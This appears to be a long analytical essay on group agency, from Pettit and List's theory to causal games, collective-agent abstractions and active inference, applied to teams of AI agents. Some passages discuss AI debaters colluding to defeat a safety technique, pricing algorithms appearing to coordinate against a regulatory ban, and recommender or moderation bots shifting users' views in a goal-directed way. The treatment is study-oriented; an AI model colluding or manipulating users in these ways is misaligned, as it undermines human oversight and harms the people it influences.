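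The group's view still depends entirely on its members and its rule, but the members' views on merging alone don't determine the group's view on merging. Suppose reviewer C now thinks the code is correct but the change is unneeded. The reviewers still split one to two on merging. Under the premise-based rule, however, q (that the change is needed) now fails, so the group refuses to merge. List takes results of this kind to show that members can fix a group's attitudes even when the group's attitude on a given question isn't determined by their attitudes on that same question.

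A group's view must also guide what its members do next. Pettit argues that when a group's authorized spokesperson announces a decision, the announcement makes it the group's decision, whereas an ordinary reporter could only describe one. An AI agent that writes "we have decided to roll back" may be doing either. It spoke for the group if the others then roll back because of its message, but it was guessing if they carry on as before.

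### What the members must have in mind

Theories of shared intention explain collective purpose through the attitudes of the people who act together. For Michael Bratman, two people who paint a house together each intend that they paint it, each intends to do so through plans that fit the other's, and all this is common knowledge between them. John Searle thought that the members need a special attitude, a "we-intention", that is more than a sum of private intentions. People in a park who run to the same shelter when it rains may make exactly the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet, but only the dancers are doing something together. Raimo Tuomela distinguished acting in the "we-mode", as a member and for the group's reasons, from acting for private reasons that happen to match.

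These theories require more of each member than List's conditions do, and less of the group's organization. The people on the beach can share an intention without forming a group agent. Conversely, Pettit counts an ant colony as an agent, although the ants have no individual discretion over their parts and we need not suppose that they have any thought of the colony.

Pettit also requires members of human groups to knowingly go along with the roles the group gives them, though they may do so unwillingly, as workers do when the alternative is starvation. An employee who didn't know their work contributed to anything the company did would hardly count as a member. He bases this requirement on our view of human action as something a person can answer for, so it doesn't automatically apply to software. A subagent that sees only its own step is more like an ant than an employee, and its limited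 view alone doesn't prevent the whole group from being an agent.

Bratman's conditions for shared intention concern how plans and expectations connect, so language-model agents that exchange plans, adjust them to one another and keep to them might meet the conditions. A message that contains "we intend" is poor evidence by itself, because a model can produce the phrase without its plans changing. Searle argued that running a program is never enough for a mind, so on his view no language model has a we-intention in virtue of its program, whatever it writes. A conflict between an agent's private instruction and the group's purpose is a good test for Tuomela's we-mode. For example, an agent told to close as many tickets as possible could close one that a teammate still needs open. If it leaves the ticket open for the team's sake, it is at least behaving as the we-mode requires.

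### Whether the group is one agent too many

List's argument for taking group agents literally has two premises. The first, which critics dispute, is that social scientists can't make sense of some organizations without treating them as agents, as when economists model firms as profit maximizers or political scientists model states as strategic players. The second is that if we can't explain a thing's behavior without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property.

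One way to avoid positing a group agent is to reinterpret the sentences that seem to mention one. Kirk Ludwig analyzes "we painted the house" as describing one event that several people brought about, without a further agent. Bratman, reviewing *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, says Ludwig aims to bring out the continuities between such cases and talk about corporations and states. Johannes Himmelreich offered the discursive dilemma as a counterexample. Ludwig replies in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017) that it works only against a simplified version of the analysis. For the three reviewers, such an analysis could treat "they approved the change" as meaning that each contributed to the approval by voting under the rule, which need not imply that each wanted the change.

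Moen objects that members can vote strategically under the procedures meant to give a group a mind of its own, which makes the group's decisions hard to predict by treating it as an agent. Suppose reviewer B cares mainly about keeping the program small. Under the premise-based rule, B's honest votes lead to a merge. If B falsely votes that the code is incorrect, the premise that it is correct fails by two votes to one, and the change is not merged. The group now holds that the code is wrong, which only C believes. Anyone who treats the group as a rational agent that follows its members' evidence will predict a merge. Predicting the decision correctly requires knowing what B wants, and Moen argues that the group agent then explains nothing.

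Pettit's robot example suggests a partial answer. An agent can have false beliefs and still be an agent, and this group would act consistently on its mistake. But bad lighting misleads the robot only occasionally, while a reviewer with a standing motive to misreport could mislead the group every time. List's realism helps a little, because if predictive success is merely evidence of agency, a failed prediction doesn't disprove agency. But his argument for realism depends on groups being indispensable to explanation, which Moen denies. The objection is weaker where members gain nothing by misreporting. That might be true of AI reviewers told only to judge accurately, but it probably isn't true of reviewers whose prompts each give them a different priority.

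With three reviewers, the explanation in terms of members is short and complete. With thousands of agents and millions of messages, nobody could work through that explanation, and a description of what the group believes and wants may be the only practical one. Being useful doesn't make the description literally true. Someone could accept it as a useful fiction, in the spirit of *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023), which offers a fictionalist alternative to List and Pettit's view.

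Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, raises nearly the opposite worry, accepting that groups can be agents in their own right but denying that their members then remain whole. When people reason together from a single point of view, some of each person's thoughts and actions belong to the group's point of view, which leaves the individual with less than a whole human life. Rovane concludes that nobody is an agent by nature, because rational unity always has to be achieved, whether in a group, a person or part of a person.

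Pettit insists that group agency takes no power from the members, who remain ultimately in charge. His example of the unwilling worker also supports the idea that members keep their own views, since someone can carry out a company's plans while thinking them foolish. Rovane could reply that the worker still reasons from the company's point of view while on the job. The dispute looks different for software, because engineers decide which messages and files an agent sees, how long it runs, and whether ten copies share one record or each have their own. A subagent that exists only for one task has no life outside that task for the group to disrupt, so Rovane's claim that the boundaries of agents can move fits AI systems rather easily.

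### From companies to collectives of AI agents

List suggests viewing group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence. Agency can run on biological hardware, as in animals, on electronic hardware, as in robots, or on social hardware, as in a company whose members carry out its procedures. A team of AI agents combines the last two. List also notes that people make up a company, so their attitudes and actions determine what it thinks and does, whereas designers and operators only influence an AI system causally. In a team of AI agents, the agents play the role of employees, and the designers are not part of the group unless they also take part in its work.

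List is mainly interested in responsibility. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed fitting. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap in responsibility, and that autonomous AI systems may leave similar gaps.

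*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, applies the theory to future AI agents of roughly human-level general ability. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and aims distinct from their members'. People might design these groups, or the groups might emerge from markets in AI services. Genewein and colleagues also expect that pressure to specialize would force agents to cooperate, and that group agency may easily emerge from this cooperation. By Pettit's standard, the step from cooperation to group agency needs an argument, because the strangers on the beach cooperate without forming a group agent.

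Centralized groups, as the report describes them, raise a further difficulty. AI agents can exchange information quickly and may all be copies of one base agent, so an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, without the layers of management that people need. But the more completely one agent directs the others, the less reason there is to think the group's aims are distinct from that agent's.

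*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) raises a puzzle about Pettit's theory. Individuals are supposed to become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, yet it is hard to see how they could do that without already being one. A designer can take this step for the agents by writing their voting rule, but a group that nobody designed would have to become an agent some other way. Evolution made this possible for ants, and training agents on a shared reward might do the same for software.

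### Votes, orchestrators and marketplaces

**A majority vote among copies.** A program sends the same question to many copies of a model and returns the most common answer. That answer is something like a belief of the group, but the group's answers to related questions can contradict one another, even though the voters are copies of one model. Suppose each copy votes to merge a code change only if it judges the change both correct and needed, and each independently concludes, with equal probability, that the change is both, only correct, or only needed. With three copies, the majority answers contradict one another exactly when each view appears once, which has a probability of 6/27, or about 22%. The contradiction becomes more likely with more copies. With 1,001 it is almost certain, because about two thirds will judge the change correct, two thirds will judge it needed, and two thirds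 will refuse to merge it.

If the copies always agree, the vote is consistent, but a single copy would give the same result. Similarly, Rovane holds that political theories in which every citizen reasons separately to the same conclusion barely involve group agency. A simple vote also keeps no record, so later verdicts may conflict with earlier ones. A log of past verdicts, with a check that sends conflicts back to the copies, would supply part of what Pettit requires. The program would still need an aim that made it act differently as circumstances changed.

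An orchestrator agent sets a plan, hands out tasks to subagents and revises the plan as results come in. Such a team can easily meet all three conditions, and it is flexible if the orchestrator is. It closely resembles a model that Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, in which one spokesperson decides what a group wants and believes and gives the members their parts. Pettit admits that we might describe such a group as a single agent, the dictator, acting with other people's help. Moen denies that a group under a dictator is an agent in its own right.

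Whether the team has beliefs of its own depends on whether anything can overrule the lead. If the lead may ignore a failure that the tester reports, the team's beliefs are the lead's. But if the software releases nothing until the tester and a security checker both approve, the team may hold back and repair a program that the lead thinks is ready. The team's view of the program then comes from several members and a rule, much like the reviewers' view under the premise-based procedure.

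**Agents that share a marketplace.** Hundreds of agents buy and sell storage for different customers. Prices rise when storage is scarce, so the price might count as a representation of scarcity. A motivational state is much harder to find. Each agent has an aim, but no state of the market encodes a goal for the market as a whole, and no procedure determines what the agents would do together if, say, the largest seller withdrew. We could only predict the outcome by working out what each agent would do and adding up the results, as with the strangers on the beach.

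Genewein and colleagues suggest that economies of AI agents might allocate resources and make discoveries in ways that no participant understands. A marketplace could do this without having aims of its own. But some of the sellers in it could meet the conditions for a group agent if they agreed on a target price, kept track of it together and had a procedure for responding when an outsider undercut them. The other traders would then be part of that agent's environment.

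## Causal games and when several agents can be modeled as one

A group that acts as one agent should respond to a change in its situation as a single agent in its place would. Causal models predict the effects of changes. Ordinary causal models treat each part of a system as a fixed mechanism, but agents may adjust their strategies when they learn of a change. Researchers have therefore combined causal models with game theory.

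### Diagrams with several decision-makers

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision comes from something the decision-maker knows when choosing. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) extended these diagrams to several decision-makers, each with its own decisions and payoffs.

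*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a worker and a firm. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and chooses whether to go to university. The input to the firm's automated hiring system includes whether the worker went to university but not the worker's temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces a hard-working person's utility by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

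Koller and Milch call one decision strategically relevant to another if whoever makes the second must consider the rule behind the first to choose well. The worker's decision about going to university is strategically relevant to the firm's decision about hiring, because a degree is a good reason to hire someone if only hard workers go to university, but not if everyone does.

A causal game is a diagram of this kind whose arrows represent causes, so it can be used to predict the results of interventions. Hammond and colleagues also give each variable a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its inputs. The mechanism of a chance event is its probabilities, such as the share of workers who are hard-working. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, such as "hire only graduates". Arrows between mechanisms show what each agent takes into account when choosing a rule,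 so an arrow runs from the share of hard workers to the hiring rule.

A rationality relation lists the rules that an agent might choose, given all the other mechanisms. Under the most common relation, best response, these are the rules that give the agent the highest expected payoff. An agent may be indifferent between several such rules, so a game can have several solutions.

### Changes that agents know about

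In one equilibrium of the hiring game, everyone goes to university and the system hires only graduates. Workers get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. Suppose a lottery now sends half of them to university, whatever their temperament.

- If the hiring system doesn't know about the lottery, it still hires only graduates. Half the workers get 3.5 on average and the other half get nothing, so the overall average is 1.75.
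- If the system knows, it can choose a new rule. Having a degree now reveals nothing about a worker. Hiring everyone earns the firm 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 per worker, and rejecting everyone costs it 0.5. The system therefore hires everyone, and workers get 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 on average.

Hammond and colleagues call a change a pre-policy intervention if the agents learn of it before choosing their rules, and a post-policy intervention if it comes after they have chosen. Someone testing a group of AI agents should decide which to use, because an announced change tests whether the agents would choose different rules, while an unannounced one tests whether their existing rules still work.

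Adaptation can also defeat the purpose of an intervention. Hammond and colleagues modeled a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Their model had two insurers that set prices by algorithm, and its main figures came from 2013–18 market data. Before the ban, both insurers charged new customers £206 and existing ones £244. After it, one charged everybody £288 and the other £250, so customers who stayed paid more. Many customers never switched and switching cost the rest £38, so charging high prices was more profitable than competing for new customers. Removing the £38 cost as well lowered both prices to £224.

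In the model, each algorithm's only objective is its own firm's profit, though a regulator who saw prices rise after the ban might suspect that the two algorithms were working together to defeat it.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanism variables to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow as well as any agent could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

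They argue that this improves on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which is based only on what a system actually does and could therefore misclassify the rock as an agent. That comparison also works poorly for very simple systems. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, describing its goal takes at least as long as describing the choice.

Under this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say that in reinforcement learning, a trained policy that no longer learns generally isn't an agent, but the training process is.

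Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, but if we tell a model that the heater now cools the room, it may well stop switching it on. Telling a model about a change may therefore have the same effect as retraining it.

### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. If it learned that it would slide the wrong way three quarters of the time, it should go left instead.

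The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by cutting causal links. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Fix every variable and mechanism except two. Vary one of the two and see whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair gives the causal graph.
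2. Where one mechanism responds to another, cut the effects of the variable it responds to. If the response continues, the system cares about that variable for its own sake.
3. Cut the effects of the responding variable instead. If the response stops, the system was responding for the sake of what it could bring about.
4. Label a variable that passes both tests a decision, and the variable it responds to a payoff. Decisions and payoffs that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

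The authors prove that this recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and payoffs are linked to one another and to no other agent's.
- Every agent does as well as it can for itself in every situation, including those that the experimenter creates.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks among them in the same order.
- Only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that steps 2 and 3 test for.
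- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its inputs in any way.

This kind of experiment could help identify a group's goal. Ten agents that keep a queue near 100 jobs may care about the queue's length or about the customers' two-hour wait. Suppose other staff start answering every customer within two hours, while the agents keep working through copies of the same jobs, and the agents know this. The wait no longer depends on their queue. If more jobs then arrive and the agents still speed up, they care about something other than the wait, perhaps the queue's length or something else the queue affects.

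The same reasoning helps to separate a goal from a side effect. One proposal for a safer recommender system is to reward it for the clicks a user model predicts instead of real clicks, so that it has no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If it learned from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would alter the clicks, then the user model, and finally the recommender's policy. They interpret such adaptation as a sign that the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. An experimenter could run a similar test on moderation bots that together push users' political views in one direction, by simulating users whose views are harder to shift and letting the bots adapt to them. If the bots then moderated just as before, the push would look more like a side effect.

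The first two assumptions cause problems when the procedure is applied to groups. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both receive the same payoff. The procedure labels all their decisions as belonging to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Sharing a payoff isn't enough to make agents act as one, so the label doesn't show that the robot and the person form a group agent.

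The procedure can also miss an agent. In another of their examples, agent A's choice affects only agent B's payoff, while B's choice affects A's. A could gain by choosing a rule that gives B a reason to help, as people do when they promise a favor in return. The assumptions exclude such strategies, so the procedure classifies A's decision as a chance event.

The procedure's result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the mouse's diagram left out the cheese, the experimenter would conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision or a payoff depends on the choice of variables.

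### Replacing a group with one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues build on causal abstraction to ask when a model with one agent can replace a model with several. One causal model is an abstraction of another if it is simpler and gives the same results under matching interventions.

Suppose three agents each run the servers for one region of a website, and each provides one server per thousand visitors. The detailed model has three decisions, and the simple one has a single decision, the total number of servers. To compare the two models, we need

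- an alignment, which specifies the parts of the detailed model that each part of the simple one stands for (here, the three decisions for the total);
- a value map, τ, which turns detailed results into simple ones (here, by adding up the three numbers of servers);
- an intervention map, ω, which turns detailed changes into simple ones (here, by turning changes in regional traffic into a change in total traffic).

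The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

τ(results of the detailed model under y) = results of the simple model under ω(y).

When a model has several solutions, it has several possible results, and the set of results from the simple model must match the set from the detailed one. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible change to a mechanism in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

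With 10,000 visitors in each region, the agents provide 30 servers, as would a single agent facing 30,000 visitors. If the third region needs two servers per thousand visitors, the same traffic takes 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 servers. If the third region's visitors all moved to the first, the number would fall to 20 + 10 = 30, with total traffic unchanged. The simple model can't predict both numbers from total traffic alone, but it can if the intervention map counts each visitor to the third region twice.

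A group counts as a collective agent if some abstraction represents its members' decisions as a single decision made by a non-trivial agent. A non-trivial agent responds rationally to some utility function and follows different decision rules in at least two situations. Taking different actions isn't enough, since a thermostat acts differently in cold and warm rooms but follows the same rule in both.

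### Groups whose members never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that some groups cannot be collective agents in this sense. A member has an independent mechanism if it keeps the same decision rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms. If every member has an independent mechanism, no strong abstraction can represent the group as a non-trivial agent, provided the simple model keeps the group's different observations distinct.

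If no member ever changes its rule, the members' joint response to any given observations is the same under every intervention. The simple model has to match the detailed one, so its single decision-maker can never change its rule either, which makes it a trivial agent.

The condition about observations is easy to overlook. Suppose support agents always refund customers who were overcharged and always apologize to customers whose delivery was late, but the simple model records both only as "a complaint". If 80% of complaints are about overcharging, the group refunds 80% of complaints. If the company then fixes its billing and that share falls to 20%, the group refunds 20%. In the simple model, the group's policy has changed, even though no agent's policy has.

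Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could give some assurance about AI debate, a safety technique in which two AI systems argue against each other. The technique depends on the debaters not colluding. But debaters that learn by playing against each other do not have independent mechanisms during training, so this proposition would not cover them.

For language-model agents with fixed weights, whether the proposition applies depends on how we draw the diagram. If everything a model reads counts as an observation, its rule never changes, and no group of such models could be a non-trivial agent. If an operator's notice that the task has changed counts as helping to set the rule, the same models do adapt. I don't think either choice is wrong, so a proof that relies on the proposition is only as reassuring as the reasons for choosing its diagram.

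### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic system is the clearest example of a collective agent with a goal that none of its members has. The actor seeks only high scores from the critic, and the critic tries only to make those scores accurate.

Jørgensen and colleagues work through a system with two actions and two states. For illustration, suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. State 0 yields a reward with probability 0.2 and state 1 with probability 0.8. An accurate critic gives action 0 a score of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and action 1 a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. We then swap the two states' reward probabilities.

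| | Score for action 0 | Score for action 1 | Actor picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.38 | 0.74 | Action 1 |
| After the swap | 0.62 | 0.26 | Action 0 |

The scores equal the expected rewards, so a single reward-seeking agent would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are. The model with one reward-seeking agent is therefore a strong abstraction of the model with two agents, neither of which seeks reward.

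Kenton and colleagues had already noted that treating the actor as a fixed part of the critic's surroundings leads to the conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. They drew the single-agent diagram as an accurate but coarser description, in which the system does have an incentive to influence both. Jørgensen and colleagues resolve this puzzle by arguing why one may use the single-agent diagram.

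The single-agent model has no separate critic, so it can't be used to predict the effect of tampering with the critic. If an engineer froze the scores at 0.38 and 0.74 before the swap, the actor would keep choosing action 1, and the expected reward would be 0.26 instead of 0.62. The pair acts as one reward-seeking agent only while the critic's scores track the rewards.

### Two agents that want the same thing

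Two agents can fail the test for a collective agent even when their payoffs are identical. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, each agent earns 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. Under best response, the detailed model has two solutions, both agents choosing 0 or both choosing 1, while the single-agent model has only the second. Because the solutions differ, the single-agent model is not an abstraction of the detailed one.

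The outcome changes if the agents use first-mover reasoning, where each chooses as if it moved first and the other responded as well as it could. Choosing 0 would lead to a payoff of 1 and choosing 1 to a payoff of 2, so both choose 1. The paper concludes that the two agents then form a collective agent. The game's payoffs are the same as before, and only the agents' reasoning about each other has changed.

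This conclusion needs a rule for ties. Suppose both matching pairs were worth 1. First-mover reasoning would then give neither agent a reason to prefer 0 or 1, so one might choose 0 and the other 1, and both would get nothing. A single agent making both choices would never mismatch them, but two agents would need a shared convention or a message to act as one agent.

Although neither agent really moves first, first-mover reasoning is less odd than it may seem for AI systems that interact with copies of themselves or can read one another's parameters. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that other kinds of rationality may be particularly relevant to such systems. For example, an agent that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does has good reason to choose 1.

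### Countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and are harmed by the world total. The researchers reduced how much citizens benefit from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and asked whether a model of five agents, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels.

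They tried three voting rules:

- Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make it worthwhile to be honest. The country then chooses the level with the greatest total benefit.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote.
- Under the random dictator rule, one citizen picked at random decides for the country.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict how changes to the citizens would change each country's preferences. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay at its level before the changes.

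| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is exact by construction. The citizens' utility functions all have the same form, so their sum does too, and a country that maximizes the sum is the kind of agent the model assumes. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from estimating the model.

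Under median voting, a country acts as its median citizen would. The country is equivalent to one agent as long as the same citizen remains the median, but a change in preferences can make someone else the median.

After each draw in the random dictator result, a country does exactly what its dictator wants, so it has a clear goal. The result therefore doesn't show that the countries fail to act as agents. But a country's goal changes with every draw, and a model that doesn't know who the dictator is can't predict it. Similarly, a team that picks a new lead agent at random for each task might pursue a clear goal on each task without having a stable goal across tasks.

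### Choosing the maps and the groups

The success with median voting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method could have fitted almost anything. In the model, a country's pollution is q = α/2 − δQ, where Q is the world total, α reflects how much the country benefits from polluting, and δ how much it minds the total. The researchers estimated δ first and let the network choose α. Whatever the countries do, setting α = 2(q + δQ) reproduces their pollution exactly. So a flexible enough network could fit countries that behaved nothing like agents, as long as their pollution depended predictably on the changes. This network had about 260,000 adjustable weights, and it could use changes in one country's citizens to set another country's α.

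The baseline is also easy to beat because it doesn't account for the changes. A fairer comparison would be with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming that countries are agents.

The step that estimated δ contains a better test. In that step, the researchers changed the preferences of other countries' citizens but kept those of one country's citizens fixed. If that country is a single agent of the assumed kind, its pollution must decrease linearly as the world total rises. A curve or a scatter of points would count against the model. Letting each country's α depend only on its own citizens would also make the rest of the experiment stricter.

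Jørgensen and colleagues put few limits on the intervention map because they think any further limits should come from the context. This allows a version of the triviality problem, since one can adjust the map as well as the goal until the group fits. An investigator could guard against this by fixing the map before running the tests.

The framework also lets some groups with no common aim, such as the selfish drivers on the two roads, be modeled as one agent, because an abstraction only has to make the same predictions as the original model.

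Researchers also have to propose a grouping before they can test it. Here they decided in advance to group the citizens of a country together. Ten AI agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and the framework doesn't identify which ones to try.

Another limit is that the solutions of a causal game are equilibria, so the model represents agents whose behavior has already settled. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that when all the agents are still learning, their behavior may cycle instead. The framework can allow for approximately rational agents by listing every decision rule that comes close enough to the best one. But it does not describe how agents arrive at their rules, and a group might plausibly act as one agent at some stages of training and not at others.

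The paper only sketches how this might apply to language models. It suggests checking whether debaters collude and whether agents that share a memory have acquired a joint objective. Such tests could take many runs, because they require intervening on many features of the agents' situation. With five features, three settings for each and 30 runs per combination, an experimenter would need 3⁵ × 30 = 7,290 runs of the whole group.

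## Markov blankets and active inference

Some researchers hope that statistics can show which groups of AI agents are worth testing as a single agent. Their main tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its outside. Once we know the values of the blanket variables, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. In symbols,

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

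*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces the concept of a Markov blanket to Judea Pearl's 1988 work on probabilistic reasoning. The concept has since become part of an ambitious theory of living things, minds and groups.

### Finding a blanket by hand

Suppose five agents handle server repairs, and each sends one yes-or-no message per case:

- Agent 1 tells agent 3 whether the server looks faulty.
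- Agent 2 tells agent 4 whether there is money for a repair.
- Agent 3 tells agent 4 whether a repair is needed.
- Agent 4 tells agent 5 whether to go ahead.
- Agent 5 tells the customer whether to expect a repair.

Call the messages m₁ to m₅. If each depends only on the messages its sender received, plus chance, then

p(m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄, m₅) = p(m₁) p(m₂) p(m₃ | m₁) p(m₄ | m₂, m₃) p(m₅ | m₄).

The blanket of a single variable consists of the variables it depends on, the variables that depend on it, and any other variables that its dependents depend on. For m₃, these are m₁, m₄ and m₂, which leaves m₅ outside. m₃ appears only in p(m₃ | m₁) and p(m₄ | m₂, m₃), while m₅ appears only in p(m₅ | m₄). No factor contains both, so when m₁, m₂ and m₄ are fixed, the probability splits as the definition requires.

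Agents 2 and 3 never exchange messages, so m₂ is easy to leave out of the blanket. Suppose agent 4 approves a repair only if both of them say yes, and that, given agent 1's report, each is independently as likely to say yes as no. If agent 4 says no, three equally likely combinations of answers remain, and agent 3 said yes in one of them. If we then learn that agent 2 said yes, agent 3 must have said no, so the probability that agent 3 said yes falls from 1/3 to 0. The blanket must include m₂ because agent 2's answer gives us information about agent 3's even when we already know what agents 1 and 4 said.

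The same network has many other blankets, for example:

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Agents 2, 4 and 5 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | Agents 2 and 4 | Agent 5 |
| Agents 4 and 5 | Agents 2 and 3 | Agent 1 |
| Agent 5 | Agent 4 | Agents 1, 2 and 3 |

There are 25 ways to pick one, two or three of the five messages. For 12 of them, the diagram guarantees that the remaining messages split into an inside and an outside that are independent given the ones we picked. Nothing in the diagram identifies one of these 12 as the boundary of an agent.

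### Surprise and preferred states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues built the free energy principle on these boundaries. According to the principle, we can describe any system that keeps a stable blanket as if it were predicting its surroundings. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which affect the inside but are not affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside but are not affected by it. For a team of support agents, customers' requests would be sensory states and the team's replies would be active states.

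Active inference applies this principle to perception and action. The system has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to what the system might sense and to the possible causes. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), so surprise is high when the model gives the observation a low probability, whether or not the system feels anything. The system can reduce surprise by changing its beliefs or by acting to change what it senses. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives the example of an animal that is too warm. The animal can conclude that it is hot, or it can move into the shade so that its temperature returns to what its model predicts.

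The model gives some observations a high probability from the start. These are the system's preferred states, which serve as its goals. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) note that these preferences usually can't change, so the system can satisfy them only by acting. Homeostasis fits this description, with normal body temperature as the preferred state.

For example, suppose a team's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a queue near 100 jobs and 0.1 to any other length. A queue near 100 then has a surprise of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and any other length has a surprise of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30. If speeding up has a 0.8 probability of keeping the queue near 100, its expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 ≈ 0.54. If carrying on as before has a 0.3 probability of doing so, its expected surprise is about 1.64. The team should therefore speed up.

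The full theory also gives credit for what an action would reveal, so a system may investigate before it commits itself. And because surprise is usually too hard to calculate, the theory replaces it with variational free energy:

F = −log p(o) + (the gap between the system's beliefs and the best possible beliefs given o).

The gap, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. A system that lowers F improves its beliefs, reduces its surprise, or both.

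### From members to groups

Active inference does not depend on a system's size. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Markov blankets of life* that systems with blankets can form a larger system that also has a blanket. If active inference applies to anything with a blanket, we can describe the larger system as a single system that reduces its own surprise and has its own preferred states.

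*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to networks of people and AI systems. In its example, you are in a dark room and work out that an elephant is there by feeling a tail, some legs and a trunk. Five friends spread around the room could help you work this out much faster, provided all six of you have the same concepts and a language for reporting what you feel. On this account, shared goals come from shared generative models.

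This white paper includes no simulation of its own. Its table of development stages lists the theory of shared intelligence as established, but a working demonstration only as "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years. The paper leaves open whether such a network would amount to a new collective mind.

Shared models also don't settle whether a group has a goal. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* describes the case in which the members' models are similar enough that the state with the least free energy for the group also has the least for each member. Everyone then wants the same thing, but the ten letter-writers also all wanted the same bill to pass, and they had no group goal.

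### A simulated school and a simulated committee

Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, simulated groups that move like schools of fish. Each of 50 members tracked the average distance to its neighbors in each of four sectors of its field of view. Its model predicted that these distances would settle at a certain value, and it steered to reduce the errors in that prediction. The members had no rule to stay together or swim the same way. The school traveled in one direction, circled its own center or became disordered, depending on settings such as how reliable each member's model assumed its senses to be.

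In another experiment, the researchers gave some members of a school of 30 an additional expectation that their distance to a target would shrink to zero. The school succeeded if it stayed together and got within 0.25 units of the target, which was 10 units away, in 15 seconds. It succeeded more often when more members knew about the target. Members ignored the informed ones if they gave too much weight to their neighbors, and the school tended to split if they gave too little. The school could reach the target even when some members knew nothing about it, so a group can bring about an outcome without all its members sharing a model of it.

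The team also sent false signals, like those of an approaching object, to between 1 and 25 members of a 50-strong school. Schools whose members could revise their assumptions about their own senses turned more sharply, and their response depended more on how many members had received the signal. This shows that a disturbance to one member can move the whole school, but it isn't evidence of persistence, since the school had no outcome to protect by turning.

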